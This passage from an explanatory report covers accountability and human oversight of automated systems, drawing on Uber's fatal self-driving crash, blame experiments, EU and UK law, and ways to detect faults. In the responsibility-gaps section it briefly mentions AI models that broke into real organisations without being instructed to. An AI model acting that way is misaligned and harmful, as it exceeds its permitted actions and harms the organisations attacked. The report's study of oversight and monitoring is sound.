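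According to the findings, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also the safety manager, with no experience in that field. About five months before the crash, the division had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom watched the recordings.

*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, emailed executives and lawyers about safety a few days before Herzberg's death. Fortune (2018) quotes him as writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. The NTSB lists only 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months, and in most of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. However,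 its count covers only cars that were driving themselves.

Within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she couldn't rule out charges against the operator. The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no detailed reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB adopted its final report more than eight months after her letter.

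Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. It also had to explain itself to the NTSB in great detail. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In Bovens's terms, the forum that questioned Uber most closely could not impose consequences, and the prosecutors who could did not charge the company.

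### Was it fair to blame the operator?

The case for holding Vasquez responsible is strong. She could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. She had at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and had completed the same route 73 times. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in the company's garage that warned drivers about it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reports that police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

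If the investigators are right about the phone, she had started a television show before she set off, so her attention didn't simply drift as anyone's might during a dull task. The NTSB also found no sign of fatigue, which can excuse missing a pedestrian.

The defence argued that Uber should share the blame because sending her out alone made a crash inevitable. Research partly supports this. People monitor reliable automation badly, and after 73 uneventful trips an operator learns that nothing happens when she looks away. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem, having caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It checked the recordings infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so regular checks would presumably have caught more.

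These arguments are compatible, since Uber's carelessness doesn't reduce Vasquez's. She is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had more control than the term suggests and could have prevented this death. But she couldn't repair the tracking software, turn on Volvo's automatic braking or bring back the second operator, and her conviction did not require anyone at Uber to defend the company's decisions on these matters in court.

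A more attentive operator might also have left the fault in place. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. An operator who braked for one of them would have prevented an accident without changing how the software tracked pedestrians. Uber asked operators to record such events on the tablet, so some warnings may have reached its engineers, but the software still had no proper way to predict such a crossing when the car approached Herzberg.

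After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. In the company's own simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

### Experiments on blame

Tempe is a single case with unusually damaging video. Experiments can test whether people tend to blame the human when the facts are more evenly balanced.

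Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who was in charge, and a secondary driver, who could step in. The researchers varied which driver was human, which was a machine, and which made a mistake. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less.

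People are willing to blame a machine, but they blame it less when a human has also made an error. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty software, and suggest setting safety rules through legislation instead. But their participants read short descriptions, while a jury would hear days of evidence, including testimony from automation experts.

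Jurors may not excuse an operator even if they learn how hard it is to supervise a car. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence for this. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed the driver most.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the hospital example in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. American adults acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some heard that an AI system had also missed it, others that the AI had found it, and others heard nothing about AI. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient:

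| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |

The small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. An AI system that made the same mistake therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame, and participants judged her considerably more harshly when the AI had been right. They judged her less harshly when they also learned how often the AI was wrong, which suggests that a hospital should keep records of the AI's error rate and be ready to show them to a court.

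The result also gives radiologists a reason to follow the system. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert leaves a record that a lawyer can use against her, so accepting doubtful alerts may feel safer. The experiment covered only missed diagnoses, and a doctor could also be sued for accepting a false alert and ordering harmful treatment. But if doctors mainly fear lawsuits over missed diagnoses, blame could increase automation bias.

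### Is anyone responsible?

Elish worries that people blame the wrong person, or blame one person too much. Some philosophers think that with certain machines there may be nobody it would be right to blame.

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that we normally hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then harms someone, neither had the control that responsibility requires. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

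In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. In the first, which they call a gap in culpability, nobody deserves blame. In the second, people cannot explain their actions to those affected, and in the third, officials cannot explain theirs to the public. The fourth arises before any harm, when nobody feels obliged to prevent it. They add that organisations and laws, as well as learning machines, can cause these gaps.

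Critics dispute different steps of the argument. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) rejects the premise about control. It argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict everything it does but still controls whether it does harm, and can be responsible for that harm because she is in command. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, some of which can extend even to the technology.

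Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, can suppose that responsibility gaps exist but asks why they would matter. He argues that those who warn of such gaps haven't made clear when one arises, and that the bad consequences they fear don't obviously follow. People already live with harms for which nobody is to blame, such as damage from an unforeseeable storm.

For most of the systems in earlier sections, the critics seem right about culpability. Officials chose Robodebt's averaging rule, and Uber's engineers decided that their software should discard an object's history, so both failures can be explained without an unpredictable machine. The break-ins by Anthropic's models come closer to what Matthias had in mind, since nobody at the company told the models to attack real organisations, though Himmelreich could reply that the company chose to run the models.

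The other gaps are harder to dismiss. Before the crash, nobody at Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of judging whether its tests were safe. A prosecutor could still find someone to blame for Herzberg's death, but nobody had been clearly responsible for preventing it, which is a gap of the fourth kind. This kind matters most for detection, because catching a fault before it hurts anyone requires someone to be looking for it.

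### Does blame make reviewers more careful?

Even unfair blame might be useful if it kept reviewers alert. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether holding people accountable reduces this bias. Participants performed simulated flying tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those who knew they would be held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Holding people accountable for other parts of the job, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

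This agrees with Cymek's finding that people who shared a monitoring task missed fewer failures when they expected feedback on their individual performance. But participants in both experiments did not risk being sued or losing a licence, so the results show the effect of having to answer for one's work more than that of fearing punishment.

Fear of punishment seems to suppress reports. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared drug errors across hospital units and found more recorded errors in the better-led ones, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. She concluded that staff in those units were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered few units and had no random assignment, but it shows why a low number of reports can be a bad sign.

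In 2001 Denmark changed the law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes can't have become 60 times more common in a year, so most of these events must previously have gone unreported. The new system also made reporting easier and drew attention to it, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

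The findings are consistent because checking happens before a decision is final and reporting happens after. A radiologist who knows that someone will examine her reasoning has a reason to look harder at the scan before she signs the report. If she discovers the next day that she and the software both missed a bleed, she can no longer improve that decision. She can only disclose the miss or keep quiet, and the threat of blame now gives her a reason to keep quiet.

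Lerner and Tetlock (1999) made a similar distinction in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of psychological experiments. People think more carefully when they know in advance they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already done.

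Fear of blame probably suppresses some reports more than others. A radiologist who approved the software's error has to implicate herself to report it, while one who caught the error has nothing to hide and may even look good for reporting it. Yet the report from the radiologist who approved the error is often more urgent, because it concerns an error that both the system and its reviewer missed.

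The earlier model of detection delay, which assumes 20 errors a day, shows how much the balance can matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, accountability raises the share of errors reviewers catch from 70% to 85%, and fear of blame may cut the share of catches they report from 5% to 1%.

| Reviewers | Errors that reach people each day | Days until detection | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
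| Catch 70%, report 5% | 6 | 12 | 73 |
| Catch 85%, report 5% | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| Catch 85%, report 1% | 3 | 43 | 130 |

More careful reviewers halve the number of errors that get through each day. But if fear also stops most of them from reporting, the fault lasts nearly four times as long and harms more people in total. In this example, the two effects cancel out at a reporting rate of about 2%. A manager who looked only at daily errors would think the stricter regime was working.

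Uber's rules before the crash had some of this weakness. The company encouraged operators to report their own violations and their colleagues', but it could dismiss them for using a phone while driving. Of the 18 operators it caught, it retrained nine and dismissed nine. An operator struggling to stay attentive therefore had good reason not to mention it. The company was more lenient about fatigue, and a month before the crash it reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

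When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber described the system to the NTSB as a coaching tool. Operators now had to answer for their attention on every trip, but any employee could also report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Whether operators would report concerns depended partly on whether supervisors used the videos to coach or dismiss them.

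## What do current laws require, and whom do they make answerable?

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Uber's fatal crash, was held accountable for it under ordinary criminal law. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, places its duties on developers and deployers, not on individual reviewers. But most of its oversight rules don't apply yet.

The Act reserves these rules for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, which would normally include software that sorts brain scans. The second is AI for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for both groups in July 2026 because technical standards and national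 authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 (oversight), for the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 (monitoring and incident reports) | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect yet. The EU didn't postpone them, but they cover only high-risk systems, and it did postpone the article that defines those systems.

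The Act won't apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the main rules take effect, unless its design changes significantly. Under the Digital Omnibus, this exemption extends to later copies of the same model. If a scan-sorter went on sale in 2027 and its design stayed the same, a private hospital could therefore buy a copy in 2029 without either the hospital or the developer having to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed changing the Act's list of product laws as part of a reform of medical-device law, so the rules for hospital software may change again.

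### What the AI Act asks of each organisation

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* sets out the developer's main duty, which is to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable overseers to notice malfunctions, interpret and override the system's outputs, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This fits the evidence that double checking works best when the checkers work apart. Other laws can waive the two-person requirement for police and border control.

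Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

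Medical devices are an exception. Their developers will report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because they already report harm to patients under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). That law is in force now and allows 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days to report a serious threat to public health.

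The device rules also come closer to dealing with faults as well as single errors. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* requires manufacturers to look for trends and report them. These can include a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, if it could make the device's risks unacceptable. The corrections made by the hospital's radiologists would provide this kind of evidence if somebody added them up.

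### One fault under these rules

Suppose a hospital buys a newly designed scan-sorter after August 2028, so the AI Act applies in full. The same change in scanner settings as in the earlier example then doubles the share of bleeds the software misses.

| What happens | Who must act | How the information can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| A technician changes the scanner settings | The hospital must ensure that the images it controls still suit the system | Nobody has told the technician that the settings affect the AI |
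| Radiologists correct more misses | The hospital must monitor the system | They correct their own reports and tell nobody |
| Corrections double across the department | The hospital must warn the developer and the authorities, and suspend the system, if it has reason to see a risk | Nobody counts the corrections |
| Other hospitals have the same problem | The developer must collect and analyse performance data | The hospitals don't send any |
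| A patient suffers serious harm | The hospital must tell the developer immediately, then the authorities, and the developer must report under device law | Everyone treats it as the radiologist's mistake |

Information is most likely to go unreported in the middle rows, before anyone is hurt. Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the developer "where relevant", and Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but Article 73 requires a report only if they lead to serious harm. If a radiologist catches every miss in time to prevent harm, Article 73 requires no report, so the system's failures can remain masked under the Act.

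The reporting deadlines also start only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. A developer breaks the law if it waits three weeks to report a death it knows about. If it overlooks a fault for three years, it misses no reporting deadline, though it may have failed in its duty to monitor. The evidence may also be gone by then, because deployers must keep logs for only six months. Every dated fault in the government and hospital cases lasted longer than that.

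The draft guidance does more for accountability. In one of its examples, a system wrongly analyses a medical image and leads a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis, which harms the patient. The European Commission treats the system as an indirect cause, so the developer is still responsible for reporting the harm even though a doctor made the decision. However, the guidance excludes harm that results from "unexpected errors" by users, and developers might try to argue that reviewers' mistakes fall under this exclusion. That argument looks weak when the mistake was to follow the system, since Article 14 requires developers to prepare for that mistake.

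Medical device law would determine whether an error made with the scan-sorter counts as an incident. A user's error counts if the device's ergonomic features caused it. That could cover errors caused by a badly designed screen, but perhaps not those a radiologist makes because they have too many scans to read.

### Whose job is it to prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Only the developer has an explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias. The developer controls the software, the screen and the instructions, while a deployer such as a hospital controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how readily people follow a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 implies a similar duty for deployers, but they present this reading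 as plausible, not settled.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that developers will try to meet their duty just by adding a warning. They argue that this isn't enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. A warning alone would probably achieve little, since even training doesn't reliably remove the bias.

Proving that oversight was ineffective would be difficult. If a radiologist approves one wrong score, a court can't tell whether she deferred to the software or would have missed the bleed anyway. Showing automation bias usually requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment, and re-creating the working conditions for a trial would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine time stamps for signs of inattention. But time stamps could mislead, because people who believed a robot had already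 inspected their circuit boards took about as long as people working alone, yet found fewer of the unmarked defects.

Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer to judge the reviewer against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which hiring software selects 30% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants. The developer's standard treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of unfairness, and here the ratio is 30/40, or 75%. The employer's reviewer may still judge the selection fair, while a court would apply discrimination law rather than the developer's percentage.

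The rule might even lead developers who want to avoid any suspicion of automation bias to design systems whose reviewers reject too many outputs. The deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences of those errors.

### When a human decision doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises, generally with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process, since a single click of approval might seem to take the decision outside the rule.

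In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to disclaim responsibility for the scores they produce. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

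The Court was concerned about a gap in protection that closely resembles the problem of many hands. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could get no explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, or from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court treated the score itself as a decision, which made SCHUFA answerable for it.

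A nominal human decision therefore offers little protection when the score determines the outcome in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even when the person has real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The court didn't specify how much influence is too much. As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement between the person and the score can't answer that question by itself.

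The hospital queue could raise a similar issue. Nobody approves the order of the scans, and a six-hour wait can cause serious harm, but it is debatable whether a place in a queue is a "decision".

The AI Act gives developers an incentive to add human review. Some systems on its list of high-risk uses can avoid the high-risk category if they don't replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Developers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give even a supporting system a decisive influence. The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk.

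Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The British test focuses on what the person did, whereas the SCHUFA judgment focuses on how much the score affected the decision. A loan officer who reads every file carefully but follows the score 99 times in 100 might pass the British test, while the score could still count as an automated decision in the EU. The consequences of counting as automated also differ. British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention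 on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

Some American laws require a person to approve certain decisions. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances.

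Requiring a doctor to consider the patient's history matters more than requiring a doctor to approve the denial. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, a doctor had approved every rejection, so a law that required only a doctor's approval would have changed nothing. The patient-history requirement sets a standard for the review itself, but someone still has to check whether doctors meet it.

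### Moving liability away from the reviewer

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person in the loop. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but still has other duties, such as having insurance. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

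If the car signals her to take over, the immunity ends after a set period and she becomes responsible again. This partly recreates the handover rule that Elish criticises in aviation, but the British car must also be able to handle the situation safely if she doesn't respond. The Act wouldn't have helped Vasquez, because the immunity covers only cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and hers was a test vehicle.

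The British law covers how failures are detected as well as who is to blame. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator, and special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn their causes without assigning blame. A driver may be more willing to admit to these inspectors that she was looking away from the road.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes who pays compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

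The most useful rule for the patient with the late scan may be that another party's mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability to her. If a defect and the radiologist's carelessness both contributed to her injury, the developer is still liable for the whole loss, though it may recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The company that supplied the underlying model can also be liable if its component was defective. The patient doesn't have to work out how much each party contributed, the question that made the hospital case so hard to resolve.

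This kind of liability may also encourage developers to look for faults. A developer that never asks hospitals about their corrections may never trigger the deadline for reporting under a reporting rule, but ignorance rarely helps it under the directive, because liability doesn't depend on what the developer knew. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a rise in missed bleeds that any hospital could count would hardly qualify.

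The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud because of an algorithm. A missed bleed is also not always evidence of a defect, particularly if the developer disclosed that its software misses one in ten. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over other harms from AI.

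### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that they can do harm. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and judging when to overrule it. He concludes that the policies therefore offer false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility when those algorithms fail.

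For example, an agency might want to use a risk score that is too unreliable to make decisions alone. It quiets critics by promising that an official will always have the final say, but nobody has tested whether officials can recognise a bad score. When the score harms someone, the agency points out that the official made the decision. Green would instead require the agency, before it adopts the algorithm, to justify using it and show that the proposed oversight works.

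The economist Johannes Walter shares the concern about false reassurance, saying in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, claiming there is no evidence that human oversight works. That is too strong, because reviewers seem to have prevented many errors in Allegheny County and Michigan.

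The best reply to Green is that his objection applies mainly to rules that require only a person's involvement. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and SCHUFA makes it risky to rely on a human decision that is one in name only. Under rules like these, an agency whose reviewers approve outputs without checking them has either broken the law or gained no legal protection from the review, and the people it harms have a claim they can take to court. Defenders of human oversight can add that an official can listen to someone's circumstances and change her mind, which matters to people even when it doesn't reduce errors.

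Green's worry still applies because enforcement is difficult. If nobody can prove that a reviewer merely followed the machine, an agency can claim that its oversight is effective with little risk of contradiction. Even reviewers who reduce errors can lend credibility to a bad process, as Michigan's investigators may have done.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the agency would do without a reviewer. If the agency would abandon the algorithm, a rule that lets it use the algorithm with weak oversight makes people worse off. If it would automate the decision completely, as Michigan did, even weak oversight could spare thousands of people a false accusation.

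## Which arrangements bring faults to light sooner?

An organisation can keep its reviewers and still find faults sooner. Seven measures have been used in practice or are supported by researchers. They address different causes of delay, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Measure | Cause of delay it addresses | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging overrides | Reviewers correct errors without reporting them | Hospitals, which found many faults this way |
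| Monitoring inputs and outputs | Nobody looks at the cases together | Hospitals, mainly for faults that stop the output |
| Planting known errors | Errors are rare, and nobody knows how many reviewers miss | Airports; a proposal for AI review |
| Blind second readings | The system and the reviewer miss the same errors | Laboratory experiments; a proposal for AI review |
| Confidential reporting | Staff fear blame | Aviation; a proposal for AI review |
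| Outside audits | Insiders don't look, or prefer not to | Studies such as the one of Epic's sepsis model |
| One answerable person who can stop the system | Everyone leaves it to somebody else | Laboratory experiments and argument |

### Logging overrides

Hospital record software often warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, not machine learning. A doctor who dismisses one can usually type a reason. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, nobody used these comments to look for faults until a student researcher happened to notice how angry some of them were.

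Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments*, then checked 4,868 comments on 120 rules against patients' records. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had contradicted the rule's own logic. Another 13 ignored something important in a patient's chart. These 75 rules made up 27% of all those that had triggered an alert in nearly two years. One of them could warn of low potassium when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the repair, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

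When the researchers ranked the rules by how often doctors commented on them, only 8 of the top 20 were flawed, fewer than the 12 expected from a random order. When they ranked them by the share of comments with signs of annoyance, such as strings of exclamation marks, 16 of the top 20 were flawed. The hospital group began emailing each day's comments to the team that maintains the rules, with the annoyed ones highlighted. This method can expose a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which a monitor for sudden changes would miss.

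The main difficulty is working out what the overrides mean. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 review of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. But staff also overrode about 75% of the other alerts, so an override was weak evidence of a fault. When overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply, a panel of more than 30 specialists couldn't explain it. The alert's logic contained no error, and interviews with staff revealed that one factor was the end of universal masking for COVID-19.

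Some overrides are mistakes by the reviewer. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites several experiments in which people tended to make decisions worse by overriding an algorithm. A log of overrides is therefore most useful when someone can later check whether the reviewer or the algorithm was right.

Doctors can't comment on a warning that never appears. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults in decision support software often last a long time and that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. A hospital with a scan-sorting system could avoid this problem by automatically storing the system's score with every signed report. Every bleed that a radiologist found in a low-scoring scan would then count as an error report, with no extra work for her. This would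 easily meet the earlier condition that reviewers must report errors more often than the people affected would complain.

### Monitoring inputs and outputs

Software can also monitor a system's inputs and outputs, regardless of what reviewers do. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Mayo Clinic team monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team counts each algorithm's runs and receives an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range.

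The weekly count dropped to zero for two of the algorithms. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change to the hospital's computer systems had the same effect. Before the team monitored these counts, it often learned of such problems from radiologists waiting for results.

In another of the team's cases, which closely resembles the hospital example, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing. Specialists had to draw the outlines by hand, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Unlike the nurses who fixed problems silently, these specialists often filed reports. But each failure looked unique, and the reports alone did not reveal the cause. The team found the pattern only when it examined the cases together at the algorithm's 2024 annual review. Many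 of the failures involved a new kind of CT scanner, whose images were often too large or too thinly sliced for the algorithm.

These faults were easy to detect because the algorithms produced no output. A plausible but wrong output is harder to detect. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of chest X-ray software, used cumulative-sum charts to track how often the AI reported each finding. A fall in that rate might mean that the software had begun to miss disease, or only that the patients were healthier.

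Such a chart would be little use for the hospital's scan-sorter. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the fault reduced the number with high scores from 59 to 58, a change far too small to stand out. Monitoring the scanner settings would work better, as long as the software recorded the setting that mattered.

Monitoring also requires keeping the data. The FAMOS platform stored its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers could not reanalyse the data from one of their two sites because they extracted it too late.

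### Planting known errors

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, which makes it hard to stay alert for one and hard to tell who would miss it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and found a smaller share of targets when only 2% of images contained one than when 50% did.

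Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners then see threats more often and get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

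A hospital could do something similar by occasionally attaching a wrong score to a scan whose diagnosis it already knows. Kasneci and Kasneci propose the catch rate for planted errors as one test of "reviewing power". They would also measure how long reviewers spend on each case and how often reviewers override or escalate, and would check afterwards whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. Planted errors seem the most informative of these tests because they can show whether a high approval rate reflects a very good system or a review that is only a formality. For example, Anthropic's test with a dangerous command revealed far more than its users' approval rate did.

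A catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If they catch 70% of planted errors and correct 14 real ones a day, the system is probably making about 14/0.7, or 20, errors a day, and reviewers are missing about six. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The estimate also requires many planted errors, because with only 50, a measured catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

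Kasneci and Kasneci call their indicators illustrative and say others still need to test them in real workplaces. A hospital would have to remove every planted error before it affected a patient, and radiologists would spend time on scans that somebody had already diagnosed. Radiologists might also dismiss a strange score as another test, so the hospital should tell them immediately after each test that it was one, as airports do.

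### Blind second readings

Logging and planted errors both miss cases in which the radiologist accepts a real mistake by the system. To find these, a hospital can have another radiologist read a sample of scans without seeing the score or the first report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a version of this for British hospitals that might let AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would report a random selection of the images that the AI had called normal. According to the paper, waiting for reports of harm is not enough, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

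Blind review is still a proposal for AI, but Cymek's experiments support the idea that two people find more faults when neither sees the other's marks. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants who classified heart sounds, but they could change their answers afterwards, whereas a radiologist's blind reading stays as recorded.

Rare errors take a long time to find. After the fault in the earlier example, two of 942 low-scoring scans show a bleed. A radiologist would read about 470 of them for each bleed she found, which at five minutes a scan is nearly a week's work. It would be quicker to start with patients whose bleeds were found another way, such as on a later scan or during an operation, and look up their original scores.

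Even then, the evidence accumulates slowly. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three systems, each in routine use for more than 15 months, that missed 15 of 580 bleeds, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283. These figures are useful estimates of overall accuracy, but with so few misses over 15 months, a sudden change would be noticeable only if it were large.

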